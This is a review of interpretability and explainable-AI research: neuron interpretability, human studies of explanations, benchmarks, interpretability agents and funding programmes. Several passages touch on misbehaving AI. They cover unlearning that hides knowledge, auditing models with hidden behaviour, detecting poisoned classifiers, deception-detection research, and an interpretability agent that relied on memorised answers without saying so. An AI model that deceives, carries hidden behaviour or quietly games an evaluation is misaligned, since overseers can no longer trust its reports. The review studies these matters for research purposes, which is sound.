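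Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether this is useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That matches DeepMind's experience with autoencoders, although neurons need no extra training. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. Most of the "unlearning" methods the study tested, which are supposed to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, hid it instead.

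In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress concepts in the running list of numbers that passes between layers, where space is short. She does not expect them to do this in the neurons, because compression everywhere would cause too much interference. This could reconcile old and new findings, since it would explain why neurons can be readable even if a model has to pack many concepts into the list. The argument is theoretical and rests partly on simplified models.

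The sharpest criticism so far comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
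| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure left out a group of neurons that handles every token. Including it, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons, and not the 7.8% that the original result implied.

A single neuron may still be readable, but nobody can read 286,000 neuron descriptions to understand one token, even if every description is perfect. Researchers would need to select the neurons that mattered for a particular answer, group them and test the result, much as Ameisen and colleagues did with features. Their substitute for Haiku used only about 235 features per token, but it left more than a fifth of the MLP layers' output unexplained.

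Cammarata says he found similar results in open models with up to trillions of weights, but testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques would work on leading companies' private designs. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary checks at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. inneratom-ai plans to test the estimate by labelling neurons independently.

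## How explanations are judged and what researchers are rewarded for

Goodfire's repair test checked whether its neuron descriptions were true. A bank buying an explanation tool would also want to know whether its loan officers understand the explanations and make better decisions with them. Most papers on explainable AI never test explanations on people, and academic careers give researchers little reason to do so.

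### One explanation, three tests

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness, understanding and practical benefit as separate things to measure. To test faithfulness, a researcher changes the part of the model that the explanation names, then checks that the output changes as predicted and that unrelated behaviour stays the same. To test understanding, the researcher can ask people questions with known answers, such as whether a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned more. To test practical benefit, the researcher compares the decisions of people who see the explanation with those of people who don't.

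Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because she has a short credit history and has borrowed close to her limit. A list of the exact contributions of 100 inputs could be perfectly faithful, but the loan officer might learn nothing from it. "Her income is too low" is easy to understand but false. Naming the credit history and the borrowing is true and clear, yet it could still lead to a worse decision. If the applicant has just moved from a country where she repaid loans for 20 years, an officer who saw only the refusal might have asked about her past and overruled the model, but the same officer may accept the refusal when it comes with a sensible reason.

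A false explanation can improve decisions. If the model is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often, including an invented reason, tends to raise their accuracy. An experiment that finds better decisions therefore doesn't show that the explanations were faithful.

People can also understand a model better without deciding differently. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn a model's SHAP scores into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases and understood that model's reasoning much better, but the stories had no effect on whether they agreed with its decisions.

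### Deciding with and without explanations

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had set the correct answers. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. The researchers chose the cars so that the model was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

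| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The last column follows from the two before it:

right decisions = 0.75 × correct advice accepted + 0.25 × wrong advice rejected

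About 75% of the advice was correct, so someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored higher than the average in any of the four groups. If people became 10 percentage points more likely to agree with everything, they would gain 7.5 points on the correct advice and lose 2.5 on the wrong advice, so their score would rise by 5 points even though they were no better at spotting mistakes. The differences between the groups followed much the same pattern. On average, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance.

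The separate verdicts made people more trusting too. Participants treated agreement between the photographs and the technical details as proof, even though the researchers had made sure the AI was no more accurate when the two agreed. Seeing them disagree didn't change people's decisions. Relying on agreement wasn't foolish, since it might be a useful sign outside the experiment, but the result shows how easily extra detail can persuade people without informing them.

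Marusich and colleagues looked for overreliance, which means following wrong advice, in a different task. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave its prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy was similar in all four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and a follow-up analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not registered that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy result.

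*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested whether explanations that admit uncertainty reduce overreliance, and found no difference in overreliance between its explanation conditions. Participants reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%).

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the loan example. Its 288 participants, most of whom had little experience of lending, each assessed eight loan applications with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was wrong about half the applications, so agreeing with it more often would not by itself have raised accuracy. Feature attribution and counterfactual explanations both seemed to raise accuracy,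 but neither result met the study's own standard for significance.

Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand. But when the advice was correct, those who saw them followed it more often and found the task less demanding. If this holds up in a larger study, an explanation can help people even when they rate it poorly for clarity.

The AI's stated confidence may matter more than its explanation. *The Explanation Scope Does Not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined some of the loan data with data from a similar study of hiring. When the AI was right, showing a high confidence figure nearly tripled the odds that people decided correctly. Explaining the individual case rather than the model's general rules raised those odds by about half. When the AI was wrong and unsure, explaining the individual case made people who dislike hard thinking less likely to copy the mistake,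 and people who enjoy it more likely to. This last finding comes from only 133 decisions, which is too few for a bank to base its software design on.

### A better result from radiologists

Explanations helped doctors more in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

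Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses gave no significant benefit. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted that choice in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw the step-by-step reasoning.

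Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. However, this excluded the cases where the format could matter most, and another analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

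A radiologist can compare each step of GPT-4's reasoning with the scan, whereas someone guessing a stranger's income has little to check an explanation against. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people's reliance on AI depends largely on whether they can verify its claims themselves. If the reasoning helped doctors because they could check it, it didn't have to reflect how GPT-4 actually reached its diagnosis, since a doctor could notice that a step contradicts the scan either way.

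### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. In the used-car experiment, one standard deviation in people's accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so a 0.09 standard deviation gain would mean about one more correct decision per hundred. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

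Even the small average gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias from problems such as poor randomisation or selective reporting, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag removed the high-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The gains from feature attribution, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did not differ significantly.

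The average includes a few experiments that found much larger or smaller effects than the rest. The analysis covers only tasks in which people choose between set answers while they can see the explanation, so it can't show whether explanations help applicants find mistakes in their records or help developers repair a model.

Explanations may also help people decide when to use AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts could do a prediction task themselves or hand it to an AI. Explaining the AI's general logic helped the experts judge their own ability at the task. This benefit could easily go unnoticed in a test of accuracy on AI-assisted decisions.

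Banks that buy explanations mainly to improve their officers' decisions will probably gain little from them unless the officers can check them. Testing a tool on past applications, including ones the model got wrong, would show whether it helps.

### How few papers test explanations on people

Researchers often publish explanation methods without testing them on people. The best-known figure comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The team searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They then read the 253 that also had a phrase such as "user test" or "human evaluation" there. Of these, 128 reported testing a method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

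The arithmetic is correct, but the true share is probably much higher. The team didn't read the other 18,001 papers, some of which may have included tests that their abstracts didn't mention. The search also looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "test", "feedback" or "interview". That list didn't include "study", so the search could miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", a common name for this kind of research.

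Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. Other surveys have found higher shares. Nauta and colleagues, whom they cite, examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had tested a method with users. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues described earlier found 11% at three machine-learning conferences. A tenth to a fifth is a better estimate than 1% for leading conferences, but most authors still claim to explain something without checking whether anyone understood.

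The quality of the 128 tests is also a concern. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Many recruited students even when the intended users were doctors or pilots, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. These questions measure how plausible an explanation seems, so a researcher could report success even if the explanation was false.

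### The case for rewarding use

Orgad and colleagues blame this kind of gap partly on what gets published. Conferences accept papers for a new method without asking for evidence that it helps anyone. A team that solves a practical problem with an existing method may hear that the work is "merely engineering". A researcher who needs publications to get a job therefore tends to invent another method.

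One proposal is to judge interpretability research partly by whether it is actionable, meaning that it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. The two criteria are concreteness (how precisely a paper describes the action) and validation (how well it shows that the action works). A claim that the work "could inform safety research" would score low on both, while a paper that finds where a model stores an outdated fact, corrects it and shows that the model's other answers stay the same would score high.

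Their main figure comes from a workshop on actionable interpretability at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. This is weak evidence about publishing in general, because reviewers at a workshop on this topic had particular reason to raise the complaint, and a single reviewer was enough for a paper to count. The figure also can't show that conferences favour new methods, which would require comparing acceptance rates for new methods and for applications.

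Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of explainability papers proposed a new method, which supports the argument better. But this may be because researchers enjoy inventing methods more than testing them, in which case changing the reviewing rules would have less effect.

Orgad and colleagues also criticise comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want researchers to compare these methods with ordinary ones too, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. DeepMind's researchers made this kind of comparison and found that simple probes detected harmful prompts better than sparse autoencoders did.

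Some interpretability research already meets this standard. Schut and colleagues found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Agia and colleagues traced a robot's performance to individual training examples and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

Practical success can also be evidence that an explanation is true, as Orgad and colleagues argue, at least when a developer uses the explanation to change a model. It is weaker evidence when the explanation is meant to persuade. In the used-car experiment, people did better simply by agreeing more often, and a false explanation might have had the same effect. A conference that rewarded practical benefit would still need a separate test of faithfulness.

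### What benchmarks reward

In most of machine learning, researchers have to show that a new method improves results on a benchmark, a shared set of tasks with a common way of scoring them. Orgad and colleagues think interpretability has suffered from lacking an agreed benchmark. Two benchmarks from 2025, AxBench and MIB, begin to fill the gap.

AxBench compares ways of steering a language model, which means pushing its answers towards a chosen concept. To make a model talk about Texas, a researcher could strengthen an internal feature for Texas, train the model on texts about Texas, or just ask it to mention Texas. According to Orgad and colleagues, AxBench showed that asking and training often work better than interpretability methods such as strengthening a feature.

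MIB covers two problems in finding out how a model works. The first is locating a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task, such as getting from "Dallas" to "Austin". The second is locating a causal variable, an intermediate quantity the model uses to reach its answer. In the Dallas example, this would mean finding where the model represents the state, which a researcher can check by swapping in a different state.

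Shared benchmarks change what researchers can get credit for. A new steering method can no longer impress informed reviewers by beating another interpretability method if a one-line prompt beats both. Researchers can also get credit for improving or comparing existing methods, since a higher score on a benchmark is a result in itself.

But researchers then have a reason to work on whatever the score measures. Simply asking a model to talk about Texas may be the best way to make it do so, but that doesn't show how the model represents Texas. If researchers cared only about steering scores, they might abandon methods that explain a model better but are worse at controlling it. MIB comes closer to measuring explanation, but after a method finds the right components, someone still has to say what they do.

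Poorly designed scores are also easy to game. If a steering test counted only mentions of Texas, a method could score well by making the model repeat the word in every sentence. Orgad and colleagues recommend checking that unrelated abilities stay intact, which would catch this. A method for finding circuits could name almost the whole network and miss nothing, so a fair score has to reward circuits for being small as well as complete. Researchers can also tune a method to the few tasks in a benchmark, and it may then fail on others.

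### Testing AI agents that do interpretability research

Published answers can also lead to undeserved scores, especially now that AI agents can do some of the research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, and gave it six circuits that human researchers had already explained. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

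For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments, and revised its ideas until it was ready to describe what the component did. This took about 14 uses of its research tools on average. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and another language model, GPT-5, judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but Haklay and colleagues found three problems with the test.

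The published answers were sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked this component on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

The score also did not reflect how the agent reached its answer. Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and asked it for descriptions without letting it run further experiments. The model scored about as well as the agent. The agent's extra tests could reveal that a hypothesis fails on new sentences, but the agent got no credit for running them.

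The most serious problem was that Claude had already memorised some of the answers. When asked about the Mary and John circuit without being given any experimental results, it listed the components and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of it. For another circuit, Claude guessed an explanation much like the published one. The agent never mentioned during its research that it recognised the task, so a reader of its reports would probably not have suspected memorisation.

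To find out how much this mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then dropped sharply. The agent must have been using the evidence, since scrambling wouldn't have affected performance based on memory alone. But its good performance up to that point could mean either that it found the pattern despite the noise or that it filled the gaps from memory.

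Another test needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. A good grouping should therefore put two components together if and only if they can be swapped with little effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21.

An agent can pass this test by remembering a paper only if the paper's groupings fit the model. But the test covers only the groups, not what the agent wrote about them, so an agent could sort the components correctly and describe every group wrongly. It could also run the swaps itself and sort the components by the results, without understanding any of the components. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

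Another solution is to hide something new in a model, since nobody can have memorised an unpublished answer. Anthropic did this when it planted a flaw for its own teams to find.

### Workshops, fellowships and room to explore

Researchers can change some rewards without waiting for the main conferences. Workshop organisers choose the topic and tell reviewers what to look for, so the 2025 workshop gave applied interpretability a venue where usefulness counted. The reward is modest, because workshop papers usually count for less in academic hiring than main-conference papers. A prize for the method most used outside the field would show more clearly that the field values usefulness, though it would favour older methods.

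Fellowships reward a person instead of a paper. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) announced in October that Mace AI, a Miami security company, would fund a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability, explainability and safety. Mace AI attacks its customers' AI agents to find weaknesses before criminals do, so it can use research on why an agent can be manipulated. The money gives the student time to work on a hard problem before there is anything to publish. However, it covers only the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew, so a student who needs the renewal may prefer a problem that produces something useful by the summer.

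Many researchers worry about that kind of pressure. David Bau, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, defends research driven by curiosity, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues give examples that support him. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a language model's MLP layers work like a memory that looks up stored information. They didn't recommend a particular use for the idea, but it later helped other researchers develop ways to edit facts inside a model. Research on how transformers pick up patterns from their prompts also influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model.

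Orgad and colleagues say they don't want every paper to have an immediate use, and they call exploratory work necessary. But conferences have limited space. If usefulness becomes one of the main criteria, a reviewer choosing between two good papers will tend to pick the one with an application, and some early work like Geva's will be rejected.

Reviewers could reduce this risk by requiring evidence that matches each paper's claims. Authors who say a method helps loan officers should test it on people making lending decisions, including cases where the model is wrong. Authors who claim only to have found how a model stores a fact should have to show that the finding is faithful to the model, but not that anyone can use it yet.

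## Grants, computing power and access to models

Funders can ask for this kind of evidence before any research begins, because they set the terms of the funding. Those terms vary widely. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a large explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. In 2026, UKRI offered British researchers small grants for risky ideas, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered money for work on deception by language models.

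| Programme | Money per project | Length | Who chooses the projects | What researchers have to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Close to $8 million for one team | 4 years | DARPA, after a scientific review | How explanations affect users |
| UKRI | Up to £482,000 | Up to 2 years | Mainly the other applicants | No particular test |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years | Its staff and outside reviewers | Better results than methods that don't use the model's weights |

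### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The programme began with a call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). DARPA wanted to help people who depend on AI systems but don't build them, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's alerts to pursue. It offered contracts and similar agreements but no grants. Teams had to report every month, host a visit at least once a year and hand over their source code, so DARPA had a good chance of spotting problems early.

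DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for the programme in the 2017 fiscal year. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These add up to about $73 million. The true total may differ, because this sum leaves out the programme's last months, in the 2021 fiscal year, and because DARPA doesn't always get what it requests, as in 2019, when it had asked for $22 million.

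DARPA funded 11 teams of developers and one team of psychologists, Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The Naval Research Laboratory was an independent evaluator. One of the developers, Charles River Analytics, led a group that included Brown University and the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, under a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. The group's method adds or removes things that a person would recognise in a model's input, records how the output changes, and turns the results into a short narrative of cause and effect.

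DARPA set two kinds of problem, data analysis and autonomy. In data analysis, a model searches images, video and other records for events of interest, and an analyst removes the false alarms. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle learns by trial and error to carry out missions, and an operator reads its explanations afterwards to decide which missions to give it next. Five of the developer teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both.

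DARPA suggested three approaches to explaining models. Teams could change how neural networks learn so that their features are easier to explain, build inherently interpretable models, or infer a simple model from the behaviour of a complex one, as LIME does. In its call, DARPA described inherently interpretable designs as important to pursue, which doesn't support Afroogh and colleagues' criticism that the programme made them an afterthought. But DARPA also assumed that the most explainable models are less accurate, which Rudin disputes, and this assumption may have made such designs look second best.

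The call also suggested two techniques that do not ensure an explanation is faithful. One was to train a second network to produce explanations, much as other networks write captions for pictures. The other was for programs to use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

### How DARPA planned to test explanations

DARPA's plan for testing was more careful. Developers would spend the first 18 months on problems of their own choice. For the remaining 30 months, they would work on common problems that the evaluator set, in five steps:

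1. The evaluator gives each team a task, along with training data or a simulator.
2. The team trains an explainable model and adds an interface that presents the explanations.
3. People carry out the task with the help of the system's decisions and explanations.
4. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy and how much the explanations help its users.
5. The evaluator repeats the measurements with existing machine-learning methods and a basic interface, to provide a baseline.

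The problems would change from round to round, so that teams couldn't tailor their systems to one of them.

Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the experiments. People would use the new system with full explanations, partial ones or none, and others would use a standard system that couldn't explain itself. Comparing the new system with and without explanations shows what the explanations add, because the AI is the same in both cases. The partial version helps show which part of an explanation matters. The standard system helps check whether a team made its model easier to explain by making it worse.

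The evaluator had several things to measure:

- whether users found the explanations clear and useful
- whether users understood the system well enough to predict what it would do
- whether users did the task better
- whether users trusted the system when they should
- whether users could find and correct its errors, which counted as extra credit

None of these directly measures faithfulness. Prediction comes closest, since someone who can say what a system will do next has learned something true about it. But good predictions don't guarantee a faithful explanation, as Rudin's example of models that predict reoffending showed.

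The psychologists, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, had a year to summarise what their field knew about explanation. They then had to turn this into a computer model that could predict how well a given explanation would work. Developers could have used such a model to test explanations without recruiting participants.

### What worked and what didn't

The psychologists never produced that computer model, which the programme's managers later judged too ambitious. They did describe how explanations work. In their account, an explanation changes what the user believes about the system, which affects how well the user does the task and how much they trust the system. The evaluator used this account to decide what to measure at each stage.

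The managers also dropped the common test problems because they decided they would learn more from a variety of methods in many different settings. The evaluator scored the design of each team's user study, including its choice of task and users, its hypothesis and its analysis, instead of comparing the teams' explanations on the same task. This probably improved the experiments, but a high score meant only that a team had run a sound study. Funders could no longer learn from the programme which of the 11 approaches worked best.

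Researchers on the programme tested their systems on about 12,700 people, more than took part in all the experiments Haag later analysed combined. According to Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video. The other 10,800 took part without a guide, many on websites that pay for small tasks.

Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, lists several lessons from these studies. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and explanations that took too much effort to read could make performance worse. He also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and particularly in unusual cases.

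That last lesson conflicts with the used-car experiment, in which explanations made people no better at rejecting wrong advice. Turek's slides don't give the size of the effect or describe the tasks, so the more recent experiments are better evidence for ordinary decisions. The results may differ because some users could check what the AI told them and others couldn't.

Some individual projects had clearer results. Researchers at Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on a program that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays and explains each decision by showing similar images from its training data. Radiologists who saw these examples could predict the program's answer better than they could identify the condition. This suggests that they learned how the program behaves from the examples, though it doesn't show that they would make better diagnoses.

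A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which someone has secretly trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears. People using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time. The researchers also found that an attacker didn't need the exact pattern, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

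Another result challenged DARPA's assumption that making a model more explainable makes it less accurate. Guided Zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the parts of an image behind a model's decision with the evidence the model relied on in training, and corrects the decision if they don't match. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains are small, but they come from using an explanation to fix errors, and an explanation that was merely plausible would be unlikely to fix them.

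The DARPA managers thought that the best teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in how people use computers, and that researchers often needed a push to work outside their own field. DARPA could push them because it funded the psychology separately and required user studies by contract. Most explainability papers still contain no user study, which suggests that the practice didn't spread far beyond the researchers DARPA funded.

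### Britain's small grants for risky ideas

In August 2026, UKRI opened a funding call for speculative research that could greatly improve the explainability of future AI. The call offers up to £10 million over two years. Each project can cost up to £602,500, of which UKRI pays up to £482,000. UKRI plans to award about 20 grants, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment*.

Many small grants suit this aim. If each project independently had a 5% chance of a breakthrough, 20 projects would have a 64% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Few funders would risk £10 million on a single project with a 5% chance.

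UKRI also excludes several kinds of work:

- small improvements to existing methods
- continuations of existing projects
- research that is mostly social science, law, policy or ethics
- the cost of PhD students, and any piece of equipment worth more than £25,000

Applicants must also explain why they couldn't get the money through an ordinary grant.

The exclusion of mostly non-technical work could matter a great deal. The call covers how different audiences understand explanations, so a team could develop a method and test it on loan officers. But psychologists who wanted to test whether existing methods help loan officers at all might struggle to qualify, even though there is little evidence on that question and the answer would help every developer. DARPA avoided this problem by funding a separate psychology team.

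### How the applicants review each other

UKRI chooses the projects by distributed peer review, in which everyone who applies for the money also judges other applications:

1. Each team names one or two members as reviewers. They must include the project's leader.
2. The team receives about eight applications from other teams. A single reviewer takes all eight, while two reviewers take four each.
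3. Reviewers have three weeks to score the applications and give reasons.
4. UKRI's staff check the reviews and discard any that show bias or give no evidence for their scores.
5. UKRI ranks the applications by their reviews, up to eight for each, and makes the final decision. It can adjust the selection to get a balanced range of projects.

Applicants can't reply to their reviewers, and no panel meets to discuss the results. A team that misses the deadline for its reviews loses its own chance of a grant.

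Applicants who review each other's proposals might mark down their rivals. UKRI says it uses separate pools of reviewers and an algorithm to ensure that reviewers' scores can't affect the ranking of their own applications. One way to do this would be to divide the applicants into two groups, have each group review the other's applications, and rank the two sets separately. Reviewers would then gain nothing by giving the other group low scores.

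This system supplies plenty of reviewers who know the subject, and their number grows with the number of applications. But if 100 teams applied, they would have to write about 800 reviews between them to award 20 grants. UKRI has shortened the application form to offset this work, but a UKRI employee doubts, in a comment left in the published assessment, that this will save applicants much time, because they will agonise over fitting their ideas into less space.

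Reviewers may share the habits of their field. If most applicants invent explanation methods, reviewers may favour new methods over tests of old ones, as machine-learning conferences do. UKRI asks reviewers to reward exciting, risky and potentially transformative ideas, but it doesn't ask them to consider whether applicants plan to check that their explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them.

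The call closed on 20 October 2026. UKRI scheduled the reviews for November, and every project is due to start on 1 February 2027. Grant-holders will attend two annual workshops and report at the end of each year. UKRI doesn't expect them to produce a new AI model or a company within two years, and those with promising results will have to apply elsewhere for more money.

### Schmidt Sciences and the rule about baselines

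Schmidt Sciences' much narrower pilot programme, which closed to applicants on 26 May 2026, funds research on detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and preventing it by changing what happens inside them. It also covers uses of these methods, such as a display that warns people when a chatbot may not be truthful. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply. Their institutions can spend no more than 10% of the money on overheads.

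Schmidt Sciences defines deception as a conflict between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Suppose a bank's chatbot has read a loan contract that includes a fee for early repayment, but tells a borrower that there is no fee. This is deception if the chatbot internally represented the fee correctly, and a mistake if it misread the contract. The definition also covers leaving out relevant facts, sounding more certain than the evidence allows, and agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth.

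The most important condition is that new tools outperform baselines that don't need access to the model's weights. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, 100 of them deceptive. Another language model reads the transcripts and catches 70 of the 100, while wrongly flagging nine honest conversations. A tool that examines the chatbot's activations would then have to catch more than 70, with no more than nine false alarms, to show that examining them was worthwhile.

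Schmidt Sciences' condition addresses the problem that Google DeepMind's team found with sparse autoencoders. But the simpler method that outperformed the autoencoders was a probe, which also uses activations. A tool could therefore meet the condition and still be worse than a probe. The call's research agenda names probes trained on labelled examples as the best current way to detect deception, so a careful reviewer would probably ask for a comparison with a probe too.

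The rule has two other weaknesses. A team can make its tool look better by neglecting the baseline, for instance by giving the transcript-reading model a careless prompt. It is also hard to establish which conversations are deceptive, because the definition depends on what the model internally represents. If researchers use a probe to decide what the model represents as true, they can't use the resulting labels to test that probe. They can get reliable labels by telling a model to lie, but a model that lies on instruction may work differently from one that misleads people unprompted.

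Schmidt Sciences also invites negative results, such as evidence that ordinary training consistently beats interpretability methods at making models more truthful. Few funders give researchers a reason to report that their own field's methods work less well than the alternatives. But Schmidt Sciences also says that signs of progress in the pilot could lead to a much larger investment, which gives researchers who hope for that money a reason to sound optimistic.

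The narrow focus on deception excludes most uses of explanations in this field. A better way to explain loan refusals wouldn't qualify, and a new kind of autoencoder would qualify only if its inventors tested whether it helps detect or prevent deception. Schmidt Sciences is also using the topic for a contest between teams that hide deceptive behaviour in models and teams that look for it.

Applicants to Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call were due to receive decisions in the summer of 2026. Schmidt Sciences also runs a broader programme, the Science of Trustworthy AI, whose awards are easy to confuse with those from the call. For example, Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 grant to Aylin Caliskan to study when language models reason towards a conclusion they already favour. The subject is close to that of the interpretability call,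 but the money came from the 2025 round of the broader programme.

### Interpretability money and safety money

Much of the money that people associate with interpretability is for AI safety in general, which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave well and limiting the damage they could do. A funder's total for AI safety is therefore a poor guide to how much reaches researchers who study explanations.

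The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Further backers have raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the project has announced its first 60 grantees. Some of them may study models' internal workings, but the fund isn't reserved for that. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several foundations set up in 2023, may also support such work but isn't reserved for it. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the fund's size as over $10 million.

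The largest of these sums is a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, to Resolution. It is more than twice what DARPA budgeted for explainable AI over four years, but it is for AI safety in general, so including it in a total for interpretability would be very misleading. The same is true of Schmidt Sciences' broader programme, which offers up to $5 million per project, five times the limit in its interpretability call, for any technical research that helps people understand, predict or control the risks of advanced AI.

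Total funding for explainability is also hard to isolate in Europe and China, because funders there have grouped it with other research. The EU's Horizon Europe programme has combined explainability with robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) in a single funding call, and China's National Natural Science Foundation has combined it with research on more general AI methods.

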